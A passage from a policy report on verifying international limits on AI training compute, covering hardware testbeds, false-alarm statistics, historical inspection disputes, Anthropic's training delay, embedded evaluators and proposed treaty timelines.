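- The system detects an unauthorised change in the chips' location.
- The system detects network traffic above the approved limits.
- Engineers repair every security flaw that the red team finds and that falls into the two most serious categories.

The testing arrangements are the best part of the plan. The host institute has authority over the red team and sets the test plan, which Lucid doesn't review in advance. The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data through hidden channels and physically tamper with the hardware. Before testing begins, Lucid and the institute will agree on a publication protocol that covers negative results. This matters because Lucid supplies such technology and would benefit commercially from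 a pass.

The pass marks are less complete. The 10% could refer to the average error or to the worst case, and an estimate that is accurate on standard benchmarks may be wrong for a job designed to distort it. The location and traffic targets do not specify a number of trials, so a single detection might count as success. If the red team ran 59 trials for each of the seven groups of attacks on Lucid's list, it would need 413 in total, or about five a week for 18 months. That is feasible for attacks that software can repeat automatically but laborious for physical tampering. The fourth mark is easier to pass when the red team is weak, because a weak team would find few flaws.

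Failing the test would have no binding consequence. If the design survives, Lucid considers it ready to become a reference design for larger systems. If it doesn't, other engineers can learn from the published failures. That is appropriate for a pilot with a volunteer, but a government could not base a treaty deadline on it without adding a rule for what happens if the design fails. The announcement contains no results, so it is evidence that the test is well designed, but not yet that the system works.

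### What a pass would mean for a large cluster

Under MIRI's draft agreement, monitoring would begin at sixteen H100s, so the testbed is realistic for the smallest cluster anyone proposes to monitor. A frontier cluster can be more than six thousand times larger. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved the scaling problem, that the system cannot detect undeclared chips, and that it is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

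The 10% error matters more for larger clusters. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could perform about 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, and a tenth of that is too little to break any of the proposed caps. For 100,000 H100s, a tenth is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the EU's threshold. At that scale, a power estimate that met Lucid's target exactly would leave too much compute unaccounted for to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP.

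However, this depends on the kind of error. If each server's estimate is wrong by a random 10%, the errors largely cancel in the total. For the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 chips, the typical error would fall to

10% / √12,500 ≈ 0.09%

If the method's measurements are 10% too low for a particular kind of job, they will be too low on every server running that job, and averaging across servers won't remove the error. A dishonest operator would look for such jobs. A useful pass mark would therefore set separate limits for random scatter and consistent bias. Tests on two servers can reveal a bias, but they show little about how much chips differ from one another.

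Failures also become more common as the number of devices grows. Suppose each server has two monitoring devices and each device fails once in ten years. Lucid's four devices might well run for the full 18 months without a failure. A cluster of 12,500 servers would have 25,000 devices and about seven failures a day. Each failure would leave a gap in the record that at first looks like tampering.

### Telling a fault from cheating

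Even very reliable checks produce regular false alarms when there are enough of them. If a verifier makes a million checks a day and one honest result in a million fails to match, it can expect one false alarm a day. If a real violation occurred once in ten years, it would be hidden among about 3,650 false alarms. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and an agreement that treated every alarm as a breach would soon collapse.

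A small pilot running 1,000 checks a day would probably not reveal the problem, because it would have a better than even chance of seeing no false alarms in 18 months. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million honest checks without an alarm, which is why the specimen uses that figure. At 1,000 checks a day this would take more than eight years, so the parties would have to automate the checks or run them at several sites.

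A mismatch may occur because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, the auditing software mishandled an unusual job, or the developer lied, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Repeating the check on different hardware removes most mismatches caused by random faults. If each check has an independent one-in-a-million chance of such a fault, both will have one only once in a trillion times. A software bug will still cause mismatches when the check is repeated, but only with one version of the software or one type of chip, and they will also appear in test jobs that the verifier knows to be honest. Cheating is more likely if the mismatches are concentrated in jobs that would help train a forbidden model, though a careful developer could make cheating look like a known bug.

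The number of alarms is also informative. If an honest prover averages one alarm a day, six or more in one day should happen by chance about once every four and a half years. A prover could still hide one false job a day among the expected faults, so the parties need to limit the total amount of unexplained work as well as the number of alarms per day.

They should agree on what follows an alarm before the first one occurs. Afterwards, both sides know whom a strict reading would hurt, and each has an incentive to argue for the reading that suits it. A simple procedure might have four steps:

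1. Within a day, the auditing computers repeat the check on different hardware.
2. Within a week, the prover supplies the server's fault records, and the auditors re-run the jobs that came before and after.
3. Within a month, inspectors remove the server and examine it.
4. If nobody has found the cause by then, the verifier counts the affected chip-hours as unexplained. A total above an agreed allowance is a breach.

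The last step ends the matter without requiring anyone to prove intent. It also gives the prover a reason to buy reliable equipment and keep good records. But each step reveals more about the prover's work, and a hostile verifier could deliberately cause faults to see more. The prover would probably insist on a yearly limit on inspections, and governments have quarrelled over such a limit before.

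### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. One obstacle was how often inspectors could visit the sites of ambiguous seismic events. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. They never settled on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

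The table shows the difference between three and seven as a probability. For the 1958 Soviet estimate of 20 ambiguous events a year and the American estimate of 100, it gives the chance that inspectors who chose sites at random would have visited at least one secret test.

| Ambiguous events a year | Secret tests among them | Chance with 3 inspections | Chance with 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
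| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 60% | 92% |
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 14% | 31% |

If there had been five secret tests, three inspections would have given more assurance under the Soviet estimate of ambiguous events than seven under the American one. The number of ambiguous events mattered more than the number of inspections, so better seismometers might have done more for the treaty than a compromise on five inspections. In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, and might still have found nothing at the site of a real test. Neither government based its number of inspections on a calculation like this. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

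One way to make that judgement less arbitrary is to ask what would deter a violation. A government that weighs costs and benefits will not cheat if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If the penalty for getting caught is five times the gain from a successful violation, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter one, so verification can be far from perfect. This reasoning fails if a single over-limit run could give one country a permanent lead, since no later penalty would outweigh that. Detection would then have to come early enough for the other side to respond, no matter how likely it was.

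A system that misses 5% of small jobs can still give ample protection against a large violation, because a large violation requires many such jobs. In the specimen, the smallest job the system must catch is about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so a developer would need almost 2,900 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the system missed each job independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about one in ten trillion. This protection fails against an attack that works every time, so a red team should focus on finding such attacks rather than on measuring the average miss rate more precisely.

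### When more assurance exposes more secrets

A government that is still unsatisfied can demand more evidence, but access that shows whether a rival is complying can also expose weaknesses to exploit in a later war. War on the Rocks draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this trade-off to explain why arms control is rare. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has only one use, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

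AI data centres are large and visible, like missile silos, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military. The evidence needed to check a cap could show a monitor how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Even a series of bare compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI may later extract more from the stored reports.

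These problems can make one another worse. Limiting what the monitor sees leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can cite to demand more access. Better analytical software detects more violations but reveals more about innocent work, so the inspected state wants to hand over less.

The article proposes "filterability", meaning that the system separates evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected party can check what information left the building. Hashes, sealed auditing rooms, and Lucid's choice to record measurements of traffic rather than its contents are all attempts at this. War on the Rocks describes filterability as unproven against a hostile state.

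A designer can put an upper limit on how much information the monitoring leaks. A weekly yes-or-no verdict can convey at most 52 bits a year, while reporting utilisation every day to the nearest percentage point could convey about 2,400. These limits cover only the reports themselves. A hidden channel in the monitoring devices would leak more, and investigating alarms adds to the total. Still, negotiators can bargain over the detail of reports as well as the number of visits, and less detailed reports need not mean fewer checks.

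Another response is to ask for a smaller promise. An agreement discussed in War on the Rocks would have the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but leave both free to carry them out. A mistake would then do less harm, since at worst a country would miss a warning, and no cap would be broken. This helps only if both countries value the warning. A country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to declare its runs.

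The trade-off between verification and secrecy is also a limited objection to inspection. Rival states already spy on each other's laboratories, so the alternative to inspection under agreed rules is unregulated espionage. People who oppose any agreement can also use the fear of disclosure to argue against one, just as some American officials used doubts about seismic monitoring.

### Anthropic's six weeks

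On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers have made few dated commitments to slow down, so this one is a good case for the six-part test.

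| Part | Anthropic's commitment | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Pre-training starts in January 2027, at least six weeks later than planned | A stock-market filing from October mentions a delay, but only the company's documents show the original date |
| Equipment | The next frontier model, on clusters that outsiders cannot identify | Very little, because other work can keep the same chips busy |
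| Pass mark | Six weeks, followed by satisfactory progress on safety | Only the six weeks are measurable |
| Tester | Anthropic judges its own progress | Nothing |
| Published evidence | The announcement and the filing | Whether the two agree |
| Consequence of failure | A longer delay if progress falls short | Whether Anthropic announces one |

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see the training begin, but it also supplies the best evidence for the delay. In its filing of 26 October, before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to postpone pre-training for "more than a month" to protect its model weights from theft. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Outsiders still have only the company's word for the original date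 and the length of the delay.

Satellite images and power readings would not help, because Anthropic did not promise to leave any chips idle. The start of pre-training is also open to interpretation, since developers usually do many smaller runs to choose their settings. In a checkable version, Anthropic might promise that no job on any cluster it owns or rents will use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new base model before a set day in January. It could also have published a hash of its training schedule when it first drew up the schedule, then shown the schedule to an evaluator after the delay.

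Whether the delay achieves its purpose is harder to check than how long it lasts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed over 18,000 security issues. These figures measure effort. Without an estimate of how many flaws remain, 18,000 fixes could mean that the systems are now secure or that their security was very poor to begin with.

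An independent team could estimate how many flaws remain by searching a copy of the systems from before the repairs. If 90% of the flaws it found were already on Anthropic's list, the original total would be about 20,000, and roughly 2,000 would remain. The true number remaining would probably be higher, because different teams often overlook the same flaws. Even this rough estimate would be a better measure of security than the number of repairs.

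### What embedded evaluators could add

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called such evaluators the key step toward verifiable commitments to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. He also said that embedded evaluators can check whether a company follows its stated practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

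To check the delay, inspectors with inside access could read planning documents from before the decision, look up jobs in the software that assigns work to chips, compare the dates of saved checkpoints, and ask the engineers. This would establish when the November run was originally due to start and when it actually did, but not whether it would have been late anyway, as large projects often are.

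METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has already shown that outsiders can obtain information of this kind. It studied Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR published when three unreleased models finished training: one in July, one in August to September and one in September to October. METR could presumably also confirm the month in which the next training run starts.

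That study was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised, whose terms appeared on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start with narrower access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

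A milestone needs fewer evaluators when it defines its claim more precisely. Verifying a starting date, for example, is a much smaller task than a general audit, and two people with the right records could probably do it in a few days. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He is right about a general audit, since six people could not read everything that a large company produces about its risks.

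Independence is harder to secure, because the companies choose who evaluates them. The terms of an evaluation can also be too narrow to show whether a milestone has been met. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, but thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo Research, one of the four, may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction would apply if an engineer told Apollo that a supposedly postponed training run had begun.

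Assurance and secrecy also conflict when a developer redacts evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show other developers how to go faster.

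His argument is reasonable for research methods but would be weak for a date. A milestone can prevent some of these disputes by listing in advance the facts the company may not redact. For the delay, the list could include only the original starting date, the actual starting date, and the evaluator's opinion on whether any earlier job was the same run.

Embedded evaluators also depend on records that the company keeps. To falsify a starting date, Anthropic would have to alter its job records, storage logs and planning documents consistently and keep many employees quiet, which would be risky for a listed company. A government that controlled a laboratory could order the same falsification at much less risk. Evaluators working between rival states would therefore need evidence that the host cannot alter, such as network-tap hashes that the other side already holds.

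## The schedules proposed for compute verification and how far the work has got

Rival governments would have to agree on who builds these tools, in what order and by when. The fullest sequence of political steps so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose cap of 10^24 FLOP is the strictest of those compared earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) attaches six stages to its draft treaty. It presents them as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and bases them on how earlier transparency measures between rivals grew into agreements.

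### MIRI's six stages

| Stage | Who takes part | Main duties | Verification it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The United States and China, possibly with like-minded countries | A joint declaration, a promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and limited declarations about chips and research | Each country's own tracking, while research on better methods begins |
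| 2. Transparency | The same two, with voluntary disclosures by others | Yearly confidential disclosures about powerful AI systems and data centres, and advance notice of large training runs | Mostly trust, while engineers develop prototypes |
| 3. Commitments | The same two lead, and others make safety commitments | Negotiating the training ban, the monitoring of chips and the limits on research | Checks on chip use, which the two countries set up and test |
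| 4. Agreement | A wide coalition | Every measure in the draft treaty | Working checks on every cluster above 16 H100s |
| 5. Preparation | The whole coalition | Research on how to build superintelligence safely | The same checks, possibly for decades |
| 6. Safe superintelligence | The world | Applying the results of that research | Continued safety and coordination mechanisms |

Scher and colleagues give no dates for the stages and set no test for moving from one to the next. The first two stages need little new technology. A government can compare a declared data centre with satellite images, but it cannot yet check the declared size of a training run. If China declared a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and carried out one three times as large, the United States would have to learn of it from spies or informants.

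The largest jump is between the third and fourth stages. In the third, the two countries test their checks on chip use, and in the fourth they apply the whole treaty. The jump skips limited operation, in which a small group takes on real duties first. It also requires that by then a verifier can continuously tell training from inference on a rival's chips at every monitored site, which nobody has demonstrated even at one large site.

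Scher and colleagues partly allow for the gap by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant controls to go inside them. But inspectors can count chips and examine cables without learning what the chips are computing. The appendix also lists bandwidth limiters among the equipment to install in advance. These would be an obvious fallback if the tests in the third stage failed, although the scenario does not provide for failure.

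### Day 1, day 10, day 100

MIRI's draft sets dates for one part of the work, finding the chips. The deadlines are counted from the day the treaty takes effect, and authorities register the largest clusters first. The first three columns below come from the draft, and the last column applies the same arithmetic to MIRI's separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Deadline for registering it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
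|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days | 73 days |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run started on the first day. This usefully ties each date to the harm that a delay would allow. Real clusters don't reach full speed, which leaves some margin. But a developer that trained in 8-bit numbers at 60% utilisation would use up that margin, and could finish a run on 1,000 chips in 9.7 days.

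The timetable has two larger weaknesses. It does not protect against forbidden post-training, which 1,000 chips could complete on the second day. It also sets each cluster's deadline as if it worked alone. Ten clusters of just under 1,000 chips would have until day 100 to register, but if their owner could link them efficiently, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation.

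To meet the deadlines, authorities should have trained their inspectors and be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty begins. On day 1, staff would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone removing chips. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to shared facilities. Governments might offer them cheap electricity in return, or buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them in secret.

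Scher and colleagues expect most of the world's chips to be registered quickly because a few large sites hold the majority, though most clusters would take longer. The unregistered chips could still be dangerous. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and even 100,000 of them working together could break MIRI's cap within hours.

### Three other plans

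Baker and colleagues order the work by what engineers still have to build. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need relatively little preparation. The layers that rely on chips or monitoring devices can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress on 11 problems the paper lists. For example, engineers need a way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design, software that can spot code written to fool a partial re-run, and enclosures that reveal tampering. The last problem for chips is persuading manufacturers to adopt secure designs in their leading products, which no research team can do alone. Pilots and red teams would then test the results, but the list gives no dates.

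Harack and colleagues, at Oxford, start from the agreements and make deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They find that a verifier could check some agreements with existing hardware, while others would first need large investments. Governments could therefore sign the first kind now while preparing for the second.

IFP focuses on who should do the work and sets no dates itself. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which companies would run jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models. AIVEC would begin by deciding which facts about a workload to verify and when the technology must be ready.

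The consortium's first practical job would be to lend out hardware. Small teams cannot afford to break equipment when one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. The consortium would also offer prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as identifying a workload from its power use or producing cryptographic proofs faster.

In a larger competition, teams would run real AI jobs under a mock treaty with each other. Each team would receive a cluster drawing less than 1 megawatt, enough for up to about 1,000 H100s, which is up to sixty times the size of Lucid's 16-chip testbed. Teams would win prizes for breaking the treaty undetected or for proving that another team had broken it, which would give them an incentive to cheat that ordinary pilots lack. The final step is a complete verifiable data centre, which intelligence agency specialists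 would try to defeat.

The next table shows how the four plans correspond to the stages used here. An empty cell means that the plan has no entry of that kind for that stage.

| Plan | Stage | Step | Date | Responsible body | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Laboratory demonstration | Research and prototypes | | United States and China | |
| Scher and colleagues | Pilot | Trials of checks on chip use | | United States and China | Can the checks confirm compliance with the planned limit? |
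| Scher and colleagues | Routine use | Registration of clusters | Day 1 to year 2 of the treaty | National authorities and coalition inspectors | Are all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents on the register? |
| Baker and colleagues | Laboratory demonstration | Work on 11 technical problems | | Government institutes, philanthropists or DARPA as funders | |
| Baker and colleagues | Pilot | Voluntary trials | | Companies and government institutes | Attacks by companies, intelligence agencies or contestants |
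| Harack and colleagues | Limited operation | A few key data centres | About 1 year into a crash programme | States in the agreement | Can each state tell whether the others comply? |
| Harack and colleagues | Routine use | Wider coverage | 1 to 3 years of intense effort | States in the agreement | The same |
| IFP | Laboratory demonstration | Shared hardware and small prizes | | AIVEC and CAISI | Has someone solved the published problem? |
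| IFP | Pilot | Competition under mock agreements | | AIVEC and CAISI | Can a team cheat without getting caught? |
| IFP | Pilot | Verifiable data centre | | AIVEC, with cloud companies | Does it survive expert attack at a reasonable cost? |

The table has the least detail on limited operation. IFP and Baker and colleagues stop at pilots, and MIRI's scenario goes straight to the full treaty. None of the tests has a pass mark that specifies a number of trials and an allowed error, as described in the previous section. A government could combine the plans fairly easily, since IFP supplies the organisation, Baker and colleagues the list of problems, and MIRI the order in which to register clusters. It would still have to write the rules for the first group of developers with real duties.

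### How long new hardware takes

The pace depends partly on what has to change. Engineers can alter software or firmware at any point in a chip's production. This can take weeks, though one to two months is more realistic. Adding a small processor to a server's circuit board may take a few months, and changing the AI chip itself takes more than two years.

| What changes | Lead time | Earliest result for work begun in December 2026 | Which chips it covers |
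|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 1–2 months | Early 2027 | New chips, and existing ones whose owners install the update |
| Circuit board | A few months for a simple addition | During 2027 | New servers |
| Chip | More than 2 years | 2029 | Only chips made afterwards |

Nvidia's Rubin chips began shipping in August 2026, so only firmware changes, and perhaps board changes in later batches, can still affect that generation. Nvidia plans an enlarged version, Rubin Ultra, for 2027 and the next design, Feynman, for 2028. A new security feature begun in early 2026 might just have been ready for Feynman, but a redesign takes more than two years, so one begun in December would miss the first Feynman chips. The first models trained on Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, appeared about a year after the chip. A verifier that relied on redesigned chips might therefore see the first frontier model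 trained on them in 2030.

Even then, the old chips would remain. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year and nobody retired any hardware, chips made before the change would still provide an eighth of the total three years later. They would include the roughly 20 million chips already counted, far more than a forbidden run needs. Today's chips would therefore still need monitoring, although new chips can make later checks cheaper.

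Board-level changes are faster but also have limits. A processor on the board could hash every set of parameters loaded into the AI chip. A cluster that serves customers would load a few thousand different sets at most, while a constant stream of new hashes would suggest training. However, an AI chip shares a sealed package with its main memory, so a separate processor on the board cannot detect changes to the parameters there. It would have to rely on data sent between chips or to storage, and the traffic between chips is far too fast for a simple processor.

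For the next few years, this leaves mainly firmware and separate devices, such as network taps. The number of devices matters as much as the time needed to design them. One device for every eight-chip server would mean about 2.5 million devices for the present stock, or roughly 16,000 a week for three years. Taps at the edge of large data centres are far easier to supply. Even ten at each of 1,325 sites, the top of the range given earlier for data centres above 10 megawatts, would come to only about 13,000. Cankaya says somebody still has to compare the manufacturing capacity for taps and optical switches with realistic deployment dates. He suggests starting with a retrofit that checks only inference.

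Location checks are among the few measures that firmware alone might provide. As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. That is plausibly enough time to change firmware, but not to redesign a chip. The bill concerns smuggling, so even full compliance would show only where exported chips are, not what they compute. It also would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which China would want to check under any agreement between the two countries.

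### What engineers have built

Amodo Design, the company behind the memory-wiping experiments, has published a *Verification SitRep* that grades progress on each component of a system based on recomputation. According to Lucid Computing's summary of the grades, there has been significant progress on the basic algorithms but on almost nothing needed to turn them into a working system.

| Component | Grade in the SitRep, according to Lucid |
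|---|---|
| Basic algorithms | Significant progress |
| Security of the auditing computers | Not on track |
| Reporting of results to the verifier | Not on track |
| Assurance that taps are correctly installed | Not on track |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track |
| Red-teaming of recomputation | Not started |

Both companies build verification systems, so neither is an impartial judge. Low grades reflect poorly on Amodo's own field, which makes them more believable, but they also support the case for more funding. The pattern matches the evidence on individual methods. Researchers can show that re-running a computation exposes a false record, but the auditing room that rival states are supposed to trust exists only as a design.

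Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the company is building, which combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s with DiFR, a method that compares a model's answers with a re-run while allowing for small differences in rounding. Separate teams are working on hashing packets, analysing power use, designing taps and wiping memory. Amodo Design wants a wipe to take minutes. Its engineers found that even locating all the memory in a server is awkward, because the devices hide the physical storage from the user.

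A less commercial view comes from a workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held for more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, alongside a major computer-security conference. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, concludes that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale but are becoming technically feasible. Many participants work on these methods themselves, so the summary is better evidence of what specialists agree on than of what works.

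According to the summary, existing secure enclaves are generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the biggest models, which take up several terabytes of memory. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference have become much faster over two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models now look plausible in the coming years. Roy Rinberg of Harvard showed a recomputation prototype that copes with the small differences between honest runs. Work on recognising jobs from a chip's power signature was still at an early stage.

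Much of the workshop discussion concerned proving which model is running. Researchers can already attempt this, and companies have their own reasons to want it, since it would reveal whether an insider had swapped or altered a model. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype that signs a model's answers so that others can trace them to a particular set of parameters. Verifying a compute cap requires evidence of how much computation went into training. The workshop summary lists that as a direction for future research, though two groups described early work on proving the amount cryptographically.

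| Method | Stage in late 2026 | What it needs to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation with taps | Laboratory demonstration, with Amodo's pilot under construction | Months of operation, a secure auditing room and a red team |
| Attestation by chips | Early pilot at Lucid's testbed | Published results and better physical protection |
| Power measurement | Laboratory demonstration, and part of Lucid's pilot | Tests against jobs designed to mislead it |
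| Memory wiping | Laboratory demonstration | Much shorter wipes that leave no memory untouched |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Laboratory demonstration | Enough speed for frontier models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of large-scale training | Design | A working proof of the backward pass |
| Gateway for all traffic leaving a site | Software simulation | A physical device |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready for limited operation | Governments willing to protect the people who speak |

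*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposed the gateway. Only the last row of the table is ready for an agreement with real duties, and it is also the only one that needs no engineering. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but their effectiveness unclear.

### A field of about fifty people

Barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification in August 2026, by what IFP calls optimistic measures. No organisation was responsible for ensuring that the tools would be ready when governments needed them. The seismic trials, by contrast, could draw on a scientific discipline that already had stations and trained staff.

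IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would have many duties besides verification. It also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. It argues that the work needs public money because it is too far from commercial use for companies and too expensive for university laboratories. A good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, less than 1% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

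These schedules are proposals, and most of the funding offered after the May workshop was private. The organisers promised quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who wanted to start organisations. Amodo, Lucid and the research institute RAND were hiring engineers. Grants like these can pay for laboratory demonstrations and perhaps small pilots, but testing a data centre by having intelligence agencies try to break into it requires a government to provide specialists and give permission.

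### What companies may agree among themselves

AI companies could try to move faster than governments by adopting a joint schedule, but competition law restricts what the schedule may contain. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. A shared cap on training, or on the proportion of compute spent on capabilities research, could look like such an agreement. Customers who proved that the cap harmed them could claim three times their losses.

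A safety motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its rule against competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that a private group could not decide otherwise for its own market. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument, though they could try to distinguish a limit on hazardous research from a limit on price competition.

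Joint research is much safer legally. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. Members that notify the authorities in time are liable only for actual losses, not three times as much. A consortium such as AIVEC could probably use this route to develop taps, test them and publish a standard. Each member should report to an independent auditor, not to its rivals, because a detailed account of how a company divides its compute is commercially sensitive.

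Companies can legally carry out demonstrations and pilots together. Each can also slow down, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, provided it decides independently. The legal risk becomes serious in the third of the four stages, limited operation under a common cap. The safest solution is for Congress to impose the cap or exempt the agreement. Officials' participation does not by itself make a private agreement lawful. A schedule that relies on companies to begin binding limits at that stage therefore needs to allow time for legislation.

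### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have taken a few of the steps in MIRI's first two stages. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues use that agreement as the precedent for their proposed promise on cyberattacks. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's official statement calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The incident channel resembles the secure communications in MIRI's second stage. The yearly disclosures and advance notice of training runs would be a much larger step, because each side would give the other information about its own capacity.

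IFP would use the bilateral talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It would also tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking machines to preserve an American lead and gain bargaining power. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the United States would give up its lead. China would have less reason to admit inspectors if it expected an agreement to keep it behind, but it may see little reason to stop if it is already catching up.

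All four plans come from American or British institutions, and most of the bodies they name are American. If AIVEC developed a tap and American intelligence agencies tested it, Chinese engineers would still have to take it apart and test it themselves before their government could rely on it. IFP suggests that national AI institutes, companies and others enter its competition, but its only examples of institutes are American and British. Including a Chinese team, or running a parallel trial in China, would expose disagreements before anything depended on the results. A joint compute trial could be modelled on the 1988 nuclear experiment, with each side using its own equipment to measure a training run of known size in each country.

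A schedule limited to the United States and China would also work only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under MIRI's timetable, registering the smallest monitored clusters takes until the second year, so the two governments would have to invite others to join before finishing the work between themselves.
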